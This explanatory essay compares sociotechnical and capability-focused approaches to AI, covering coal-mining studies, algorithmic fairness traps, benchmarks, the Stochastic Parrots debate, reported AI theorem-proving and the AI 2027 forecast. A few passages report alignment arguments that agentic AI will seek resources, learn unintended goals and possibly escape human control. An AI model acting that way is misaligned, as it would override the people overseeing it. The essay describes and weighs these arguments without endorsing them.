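# Sociotechnical and capability-focused views of AI: disputed forecasts and shared concern about present harms

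## The two approaches and the evidence each relies on

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where to start their analysis. The sociotechnical approach treats AI software as part of one system that also includes its users, the organisation that bought it, the rules it falls under and the incentives of everyone involved. The capability-focused approach starts from what AI models can do and how fast their capabilities are growing, and derives both benefits and risks from that.

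When a model passes a medical licensing exam, a capability-focused reader treats the result as part of a trend and asks when models will be able to do the rest of a doctor's work. A sociotechnical reader asks who in the hospital would use the model and how closely the exam resembles a day on the ward. Both questions are reasonable, but they lead to very different forecasts. The two groups have argued for several years about those forecasts, and about whether talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm that AI has already done.

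### From coal mines to computers

The word "sociotechnical" comes from British coal mining. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that in 1949 productivity in the newly nationalised industry lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 percent. Eric Trist worked at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. Ken Bamforth, a trainee there and former miner, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a new seam where the men worked in small groups, swapped jobs and shifts among themselves and needed little supervision. Output was high and absenteeism was low. The miners explained that they had adapted the arrangement from the days before mechanisation, when a small group took charge of the whole job.

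Most pits had adopted the "longwall" method, in which a large workforce cut one long face of coal over three shifts, with each man doing a single task. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, examined how this affected the miners as a working group. Engineers had been designing whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require, and Trist concluded that they had more choice than they thought. He proposed treating a workplace as a "socio-technical system" of people and equipment, in which output and job satisfaction both depend on how well the two fit together.

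In a later Tavistock study, *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid only for its own task. On the other face, 41 men worked as one team, rotated jobs and split their pay equally. The cuttermen on the conventional face were paid by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal behind for the next group to dig out. Men on that face spent about a third of their working time on side tasks, most of which one group had created for another. The shared team spent almost no time on such tasks. Absence was 20 percent on the conventional face and 8.2 percent on the shared one, and output per man-shift was 3.5 tons and 5.3 tons. Geology and haulage accounted for some of the difference in output. After adjusting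 for both, the researchers estimated that the conventional face was working at 78 percent of its potential and the shared face at 95 percent.

The comparison covers only one coalface of each kind, and the researchers claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. The men on the shared face had also chosen their own teammates, so part of the difference may come from who joined. Even so, both faces used the same machines, so nobody could have predicted the gap by inspecting them.

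The information-systems researcher Enid Mumford carried the Tavistock principles from mining to computing with ETHICS (1983), a procedure for designing computer systems. According to *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* (2026), a review of theory in that field, the Tavistock group provided a powerful guide to design, but it looked for a good fit between people and technology and did not explain how the two keep changing each other. Scholars in science and technology studies, a field developed by sociologists and historians, studied this mutual change, and most sociotechnical writing about AI draws on their work. In *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, a guide for policymakers from the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf (2024) write that the approach considers organisational bureaucracy, labour practices, social conventions and power in addition to engineering.

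### Five traps, and one court

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) wrote *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* for computer scientists who were trying to build fair machine-learning systems and who defined fairness in terms of a model's inputs and outputs. Selbst and colleagues called this a category error, because fairness is a property of the institution that uses the model, such as a court or an employer, and the model is only one part of that institution. They described five traps that follow from the error, and the risk scores that American courts use illustrate all five.

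Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, set bail or order detention. A risk-assessment tool gives the judge a score, commonly an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool recommends release for 70 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups, so its designers can show that it treats the groups alike. If the judge follows every recommendation for one group but overrules ten of the 70 for the other, the court releases 70 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, even though the model has not changed. Evaluating only the tool is an example of the *framing trap*, the failure to model the whole system in which fairness has to hold. The problem occurs in practice because judges do not follow the scores consistently.

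The *portability trap* is the assumption that code that is fair in one setting will be fair in another. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and the same classification method can predict missed court dates, loan defaults or bad hires. But a score that suits one county's court may serve the next county badly, even for the same task, because local fairness concerns differ. Selbst and colleagues compare this with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa. The equipment failed there, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how they paid for electricity.

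The *formalism trap* is the belief that a formula can capture what fairness means. A famous example is the dispute over the COMPAS risk score. Journalists at ProPublica showed that the score's error rates differed between groups, and its maker, Northpointe, answered that its accuracy was the same across groups. Both can be right, as an example shows. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of the future reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. It then flags 50 people in group A, including 20 of the 50 who would not have reoffended, and 20 people in group B, including eight of the 80 who would not have. A person who would not reoffend therefore has a 40 percent risk of a false flag in group A and a 10 percent risk in group B. Mathematics cannot determine which equality a court should want,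 and Selbst and colleagues think the choice has to depend on context. In a criminal court a false flag can keep someone locked up, while a hiring filter that lets through a weak candidate leads to an unnecessary interview. They add that fairness in law is often about procedure. Firing someone over race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, though the outcome is identical.

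Scores also change the people who read them, and designers who overlook this fall into the *ripple effect trap*. Judges might defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it, and their habits may change after they have seen many scores. The effect could be greater at sentencing. Judges punish for at least seven recognised reasons, including deterrence, rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from the public. The risk score measures only the last of these, which may lead judges to disregard the others.

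The last trap is the *solutionism trap*, the assumption that the remedy must involve technology. Missing a court date may be a sign of poverty. If so, help with the bus fare might do more than a better score, but a team that starts with the software will never compare the two.

Selbst and colleagues illustrate their argument with examples, but they did not count how often tools with fairness guarantees fail in court. They concede that no designer can model every social factor. They advise only that designers draw the boundary of the system around at least one social element as well as the technical one, and be clear about where it lies. For the risk score, that could mean modelling how judges respond to it.

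### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), a team at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, turned the same idea into a scheme for safety testing. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, they drew on safety engineering, where engineers used to test a system one component at a time and found that this does not work where software and people interact freely. The team proposed three levels of evaluation, each of which adds context, and used misinformation as the running example.

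At the *capability* level, testers examine the AI system on its own, asking it factual questions and counting the false answers. At the *human interaction* level, they study whether people come to believe the falsehoods, which depends on who is using the system, for what purpose, and whether the application clearly labels AI-generated content. At the *systemic impact* level, researchers study effects on a whole society, such as a loss of trust in shared media. These effects depend partly on whether a country has institutions that people turn to for reliable information.

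Results at one level do not determine results at the next. A model that often invents facts may do little damage among users who check everything, and a more accurate model might do more damage if its users stop checking. Weidinger and colleagues collected every evaluation of social and ethical risk they knew of up to October 2023. Most were at the capability level, three quarters dealt only with text, and none covered video. They suspect that developers contribute to the focus on capabilities, because the tests they publish when they launch a model are mostly capability tests.

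### Starting from the models

Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation critical but insufficient. Most capability-focused writers could agree. They differ in expecting capabilities to grow so much that present institutions and habits will be a poor guide to what happens.

Capability-focused forecasters base their confidence first on scaling, the observation that models improve predictably as developers make them bigger. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) measured the loss, which is how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell smoothly as training computation C increased, roughly in proportion to C to the power −0.05, so ten times the computation reduces the loss by about 11 percent. This trend held over many orders of magnitude, and the larger models could do things that the smaller ones could not.

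The loss does not directly measure those abilities, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to assess them and compare models. Benchmarks raise the problem of construct validity, or how far a test measures what people take it to measure. A high score on medical licensing questions shows that a model can answer such questions, but the claim that it can practise medicine needs further evidence. Deborah Raji and colleagues raised this objection in 2021 to benchmarks that researchers were treating as measures of general ability. Johnson (2026) goes further in *Measuring the Machine*, arguing that benchmarks help shape what a model appears to be, so a single score can hide whose values and assumptions went into the test.

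METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a measure that tries to get closer to real work. Its researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks and time them, then give the same tasks to a model. Short tasks are usually easier for the model than long ones, so the researchers can fit a curve for the chance p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here k sets how steeply success drops off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the length, in human working time, of tasks that the model completes half the time (p = 1/2). In its first report, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, more than a threefold increase each year.

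The time horizon is easy to misread. A four-hour horizon does not mean that the model runs for four hours, and a 50 percent success rate is low for most jobs. If k is 1, the same model reaches 80 percent success only on one-hour tasks. METR's early tasks also came mostly from software and related fields and had clear criteria for success, whereas a lot of office work is outside those fields and lacks such criteria. The measure has better construct validity than an exam, but the validity problem returns when people read it as a forecast for work in general.

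Writers who extend such curves expect them to lead to strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that does virtually everything the best humans can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence would go further, far outperforming the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. These writers therefore care a great deal about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and keep to the limits that people intend. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lays out the usual argument for alarm. More capable systems will act with more agency, taking long sequences of steps towards a goal without supervision. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so such systems will tend to gather them, and their aims are then likely to clash with human welfare. Researchers support that last step with cases in which a system learned a goal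 that its designers did not intend. This argument is perhaps weakest where it extends those cases, many of them small, to systems that nobody has built yet.

### Disagreements within each side

Writers who take a sociotechnical view disagree about how capable the technology is. The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru doubt that language models have the abilities people credit them with, and Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), treat much of the talk about machine intelligence as marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that capabilities are growing but deny that crossing any threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. They expect slow diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology through an economy together with the changes to work and rules that its use requires. The AI Now Institute,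 a policy research group in New York, focuses first on corporate power, including who owns the computing power and data and who decides where AI is used. Its concern applies at almost any level of capability, to a weak model that a government buys anyway as well as to a very strong one controlled by three companies.

Capability-focused writers agree about the trends in AI capability but draw opposite conclusions from them. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that companies should build AI as fast as they can. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that governments should stop the work altogether. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written at length about the diseases that powerful AI could cure and has also warned of catastrophe.

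Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are mainly cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people draw on what other people know. They reject the premise, shared by many people on both sides, that the models are mainly intelligent agents, whether real or fake. A price sums up scattered knowledge about supply and demand, and a language model similarly sums up a vast body of text. A technology without goals of its own can still cause upheaval, as print did when it transformed Europe. The comparison seems to fit a chatbot that summarises documents better than it fits an AI agent that plans and carries out a long task by itself.

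It is tempting to map all this onto a better-known quarrel, "AI ethics" against "AI safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the stereotypes: ethics researchers care about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers and see the root of the trouble in society, while safety researchers care about extinction and see a technical problem. The three scholars reject the picture of two camps but do find real differences. The main one is how likely people think it is that AI will escape human control. Another is whether to give priority to the greatest number, future generations included, or to the people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Both groups tend to think that technology companies do not take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies. (Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their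 references to protect individuals, which makes parts of their account hard to check and also says something about the mood in 2024.)

That quarrel divides people by the harm they worry about, while the contrast between sociotechnical and capability-focused work divides them by what they examine first. The two divisions do not match. Selbst and colleagues criticised researchers who studied discrimination, a standard ethics topic, but examined only the model. Weidinger's team works on safety and wants to study users and institutions. Safety research as a whole does not centre on extinction either. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, an ordinary engineering problem. However, its search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the writing on extinction appears.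 Harding and Kirk-Giannini would drop the boundary between ethics and safety and count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research, though they admit that people in the field often do not use the word that way.

### Records and trend lines

The two approaches also collect different evidence. Sociotechnical researchers rely on outside audits of systems already in use, on court records, which can make a company's internal documents public, and on fieldwork of the kind Trist did underground. This evidence can establish that a particular person was harmed and trace the steps that led to the harm, including steps that no test of the software would have revealed.

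Evidence from court records comes late, because a lawsuit takes years and the developer may have replaced the model several times before a judge rules. The cases are also few, and many come to light because something went badly wrong, so they seldom show how often the same system did no harm or did some good. The greatest risk in relying on such records is assuming that the effects of future systems won't exceed those of past ones. Slow uptake of the last generation of models is some evidence about the next, but it is weaker evidence if the next can do things the last could not.

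Capability-focused researchers rely on trend lines and controlled tests. They can repeat a test, run it on every new model and finish before release. They can also probe for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, such as help with making a weapon. But they tend to miss what happens when people use a system. A user may, like Selbst's judge, overrule it or trust it too much, and an employer may have to reorganise an office before the software is any use. Trend lines also show only past growth, so anyone who extends one needs a separate reason to think that the causes of the growth will last.

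Neither group can rely only on its own kind of evidence. Forecasters have to make assumptions about institutions to draw conclusions about jobs or safety, even if they haven't studied institutions. Sociotechnical researchers also have to use forecasts at times. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system's direct effects on society may stay unknown until after its release, and they suggest working until then from forecasts or from experience with comparable technologies.

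## The Stochastic Parrots paper and what language models can do

Much of the sociotechnical criticism of language models goes back to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021 by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. A language model is a program that learns from text to predict which words are likely to come next, and the paper asked whether such models could be too big. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned of harm from biased training data, energy use, undocumented data and fluent text that readers take too seriously. They also argued that the models manipulate the form of language and have no access to its meaning. A system can waste energy and spread prejudice whether or not it understands anything, so it is a mistake to accept or reject the paper whole, as people tend to do.

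The paper is also famous for Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, where she co-led the ethical AI team. Google fired her in 2020 for writing it, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), though the company maintained that she had resigned. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

### The warnings about harm

In 2019 the language model BERT had 340 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. By 2021 Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues considered the environmental harm from this growth first. They cited an estimate by Emma Strubell's group that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 57 times what an average person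 emits in a year.

That figure was badly wrong. David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated it later in 2021 and got 3.2 tonnes. But they also estimated 552 tonnes for training GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, so emissions from training were still a concern. Bender and colleagues also made points about energy that did not depend on the wrong figure. They argued that running a popular model might use far more energy over time than training it, and that the people climate change hits first gain least from the models. The Maldives, for example, may be under water by 2100, and nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

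"Stochastic Parrots" warns that young people and people in rich countries are overrepresented online, and that developers narrow the sample further when they choose and filter pages. OpenAI chose web pages for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from Reddit, where about two thirds of American users were men. The developers of another large dataset removed every page that contained any of roughly 400 "bad" words. This removed pornography, but also pages on which gay and transgender people wrote about their own lives. Nobody knows what datasets this large contain, so Bender and colleagues advised developers to build only datasets they could document.

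Readers also find meaning in fluent text even when it has none or the meaning is wrong. In an interview with The Markup, Gebru recalled an example from the paper in which a Palestinian man posted "good morning", Facebook's software translated it as "attack them", and police arrested him. Because the translation read naturally, it didn't look suspicious, as a garbled one would have.

### The octopus on the cable

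Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine and without reference to meaning. The title's "stochastic parrots" refers to this process ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They rely on an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), in which Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. The response essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute over this claim to a blog post and a Twitter argument of 2018, the "Semantics Megathread".

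Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as ink on paper or bytes in a file. Let E be the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the things that speakers want to get across. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I that contains every pair (e, i) in which someone can use the expression e to convey the intent i, and to understand e is to recover i from it. Intents usually concern something outside language. Someone who asks a friend to open the window, for example, has an actual window in mind. A language model's training data contain only expressions, without the intents paired with them, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text will let it learn the relation.

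They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It cannot see the islands and knows no English at first, but it excels at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and begins to reply in B's place.

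The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply with praise, because B used to respond to A's ideas that way. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus knows which words tend to surround "bear" and "stick" but has never encountered either thing, so it cannot work out a defence. If A survives, A will notice that something is wrong with B. In a profile of Emily Bender for *New York* magazine, Weil described the octopus's problem as a lack of access to real-world referents, the things that words stand for.

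Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the bear message and the prompt "Three plus five equals". They printed five of its attempts at the sum as evidence that GPT-2 could not solve it, and argued that no pure language model could.

### A narrow claim and a broad one

The narrow version of the argument is that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. The broad version is that such a system cannot reason reliably, because reasoning requires meaning. Bender and Koller's definitions support only the narrow version. Their remark about arithmetic belongs to the broad version because it predicts what a model will be unable to do.

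That prediction had already failed when they presented the paper. In May 2020, two months earlier, OpenAI published its results for GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text. GPT-3 could add three and five. Given some worked examples, it added two-digit numbers with 100 percent accuracy and three-digit numbers with about 80 percent. It got only about one in ten five-digit sums right, so it had probably not learned the general method of carrying.

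A defender can reply that writing "eight" after "three plus five equals" is still only form. This protects the narrow version of the argument, but if no answer could ever count as evidence of meaning, then a good enough octopus might also have given A sound advice about the bear, and its failure in the story proves nothing. Bender and Koller need the lack of meaning to show up in behaviour eventually. It may also matter that A and B had never discussed bears. An octopus that had listened to centuries of messages about bears, sticks and weapons would be much better prepared to help, and its situation would be closer to that of a model trained on most of the public internet.

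Others reject the narrow version. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Stochastic parrot*, holds that "to predict the next word accurately, you have to understand the sentence". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the name, a model has to follow the plot. This argument concerns what training rewards, and it leaves open whether training produces understanding or some shortcut that scores nearly as well.

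Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a small case in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. The model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The researchers could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position. So the model had learned something like a board from form alone and was using it to predict moves.

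This is good evidence against the idea that text-only training can produce only surface patterns. It doesn't settle the question for ordinary language, because a list of Othello moves fixes the position completely, while a message about a bear leaves out nearly everything about the bear. A weaker form of the narrow version is probably still true, namely that text carries a lot of information about the world, but unevenly, and that a model with no other source cannot check any of it.

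### Theorems from AI in 2026

Evidence against the broad version has since come from a problem much harder than addition. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Erdős thought that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane could grow only slightly faster than n. The model proved that some arrangements have more such pairs than he thought possible. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month.

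On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A swarm of 10,000 AI agents produced the solution, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*. In early October the company released more than 700 papers at once, covering hundreds of problems.

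Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had built a large body of theory. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2^n attempts. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. The new algorithm needs only 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, confirmed the result, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in October. Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human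 input.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Revue21's *Maths et IA* dates the announcement to 20 November. Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are spread out. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* puts the proof at 17 million lines, which Lean checked. On 4 December OpenAI released six papers by an internal model that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous stretching but not under smooth stretching. The news site GeekRadar reported that Lean has checked the main result too.

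The broad version is hard to defend after this. Even if the models make huge numbers of guesses and a checker discards the bad ones, the models have to be very good at choosing which steps to propose. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, with ten plausible options at each. That gives 10^50 possible proofs, and a checker that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27.

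The 2026 results show that these systems can reason at the highest level, but not how reliably they do it. A system can find a great proof in one attempt out of thousands and be wrong in most of the others, and when Lean rejects the failures, the public sees only the success. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier-Stokes. Outside mathematics there is seldom a checker, and strong models still fail at some tasks that people find easy. The results don't measure how often a model is wrong when its answer goes unchecked, such as an answer about someone's tax return.

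### Whether a proof checker supplies meaning

Today's leading models first learn to predict words from text, then go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and a program marks four answers correct. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. A simple version of the method subtracts this average from each reward, so correct attempts count as +0.75 and wrong ones as −0.25. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a description of this approach in 2025. Training with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format raised its text-trained base model's score from 15.6 to 71 percent on a mathematics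 competition for strong school pupils.

Bender and Koller wrote that their argument does not apply to training data that contain more than form. In one of their examples, they argued that a model trained on every Java program, but never shown what any program does when it runs, could not learn to run one. If the model fails because it never sees the results of running programs, a reward that depends on running the code supplies what was missing, and a reward from a proof checker should do the same for mathematics. Models trained with such rewards therefore fall outside the narrow version on Bender and Koller's own terms.

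Lean also manipulates symbols and has no more contact with meaning than the octopus has, but in mathematics this may not matter. Its rules are sound, so any statement it accepts follows from the axioms, and its verdict therefore carries information about truth that word frequencies do not. A model that has learned from proofs and code has this kind of check in those areas, but for much of the rest, such as questions about bears, it learns from ratings by people, who may simply prefer a confident tone. Many models now also train on images, which gives them another source besides text. Lean can change what a model learns only if developers use it during training. Checking a finished proof helps people decide whether to believe it but does not change the model.

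Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) reported a result that should worry anyone who defends the narrow version by pointing to reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models solved as many problems or more when given hundreds of tries. The ability to find the solutions may therefore have been there already, from text prediction, with reinforcement learning mainly making good attempts more frequent. Companies have used far more reinforcement learning since, and the result may not hold for the models of 2026. If it does hold, text alone taught the models more than Bender and Koller thought possible.

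### What Bender and Gebru say now

None of this has much changed the views of the paper's two best-known authors. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna describe language models as machines for extruding synthetic text. They group people who fear AI with people who promote it, because both believe that autonomous and powerful AI is inevitable. They call the evidence for the catastrophes the first group predicts thin or "even nonexistent". Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) repeated those passages in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* in September, nine days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, and mocked a subculture that believes it is building a "machine god". In May, Bender had told the BBC that company warnings about dangerous models were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty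 Associate says* (2026).

Part of Bender's position is moral, and no theorem that a program proves could refute it. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) lists the "computational metaphor" among the ways AI research and marketing dehumanise people. On this view, describing a program as a mind also treats the mind as a program. One can share that worry and still think that the programs prove theorems.

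Gebru commented on the mathematics directly in an interview with WIRED in September 2026. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, an Argentine article from the same month, reports that she argues OpenAI uses complex mathematical advances to impress lay people and spread a story about a superintelligence that does not exist, and that politicians act on press releases when they should be asking mathematicians. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she objects that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. In Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she is exasperated at having to tell reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist", and suspects that the rhetoric serves stock market flotations and defence contracts. She and Bender also think this rhetoric distracts from present harm, a criticism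 they made of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

Gebru disputes what the companies conclude from the proofs, and on this she has a fair point. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence about only one field, so it does not show that a model is superintelligent. People with no stake in her theory also support the charge of marketing. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic turned mathematics into "an unusual form of marketing", and 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed an open letter against the industry's race to solve problems.

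But a politician who took her advice and asked mathematicians would not hear that the systems are parrots. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that OpenAI's October result on the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal." Revue21 reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, said on French radio that the October papers had made him cry and had annihilated his area of research. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, made an objection that assumes the Riemann proof works but holds that it does little for human understanding: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

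Gebru also has a more technical objection. She told Scientific American in June that the field neglects basic practices, such as documenting data and keeping training material out of tests. This is a serious problem for exam-style benchmarks, where a high score may reflect answers that were in the training data. The objection is much weaker for open problems, because nobody had written down an answer, but it still applies. The same Hindustan Times article mentions a mathematician who suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished Navier-Stokes work. OpenAI denies this, and without documentation outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

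Some critics who share most of Bender's and Gebru's concerns have stopped using the phrase "stochastic parrots". The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, explains that anyone who says it gets "a hundred AI bros telling you it's not how it works", and that other metaphors are available. Dropping the phrase seems sensible, because a critic who opposes a hiring tool on the grounds that its model understands nothing will lose the audience each time a model does something clever, even though the tool may be just as biased as before.

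### Which warnings the companies have accepted

The warnings about harm have held up much better than the theory, and some were already in the companies' own papers. The bias section of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported that, for 83 percent of the 388 occupations tested, the model was more likely to follow the occupation with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. In December 2021 Weidinger's team at DeepMind published a catalogue of 21 risks from language models, including discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. Developers now routinely test for bias before releasing a model.

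OpenAI also accepted the warning about fluent text and extended it to models that are usually right. Bender and colleagues had worried that readers would find meaning in text that a model produced without understanding. The safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 lists "overreliance" as a risk even when a model is usually right, because its users may stop checking its output.

Companies accept that energy use is a real concern but dispute how much energy the models use. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini models uses 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a microwave oven uses in one second. A billion of these prompts a day would use roughly 88 gigawatt-hours a year, excluding training, video and agents that run for hours. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) was right that running the models could become a large part of their total energy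 use.

Documentation is the area where things have gone worst. The large developers ignored the paper's advice to build only datasets that they could document. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had built its dataset, citing competition and safety. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, so the warning about documentation had more effect on lawmakers than on the companies.

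That advice depended partly on the theory of meaning. If a bigger model only imitates language more convincingly, then training it on more data with more energy adds little of value, and almost any harm outweighs the benefit. The benefits now include new mathematics, so they are substantial enough to weigh against the harms. The harms still fall mostly on people who don't benefit.

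## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two groups published long forecasts about AI, coincidentally two weeks apart. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by December 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that it will transform the economy over decades.

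Most of the public argument has been about the dates, but these depend on two different models of the steps by which better AI would change the world. Kokotajlo's team concentrates on what happens inside one AI company, while Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on what has to happen between that company and an organization such as a hospital.

The scenario is faster than some of the team expected. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called it roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he thought things would probably go more slowly.

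### From automated coding to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through four milestones. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a *superhuman coder*, which does the programming in AI research as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times faster, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human researcher. In August it has a *superhuman AI researcher*, which also chooses the experiments and interprets the results. By November its AI is vastly better at research than any human, and in December it is superintelligent in every field. At each step the AI does more of the work of building its successor, which forecasters call recursive self-improvement.

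In *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assigned each milestone a research speed-up. A speed-up of 5 means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. They also estimated how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Research speed-up | Human-only years to the next milestone (median) |
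|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

(The four years come with a 15 percent chance of zero, because the first superhuman coder might already be good enough at the rest of the job.)

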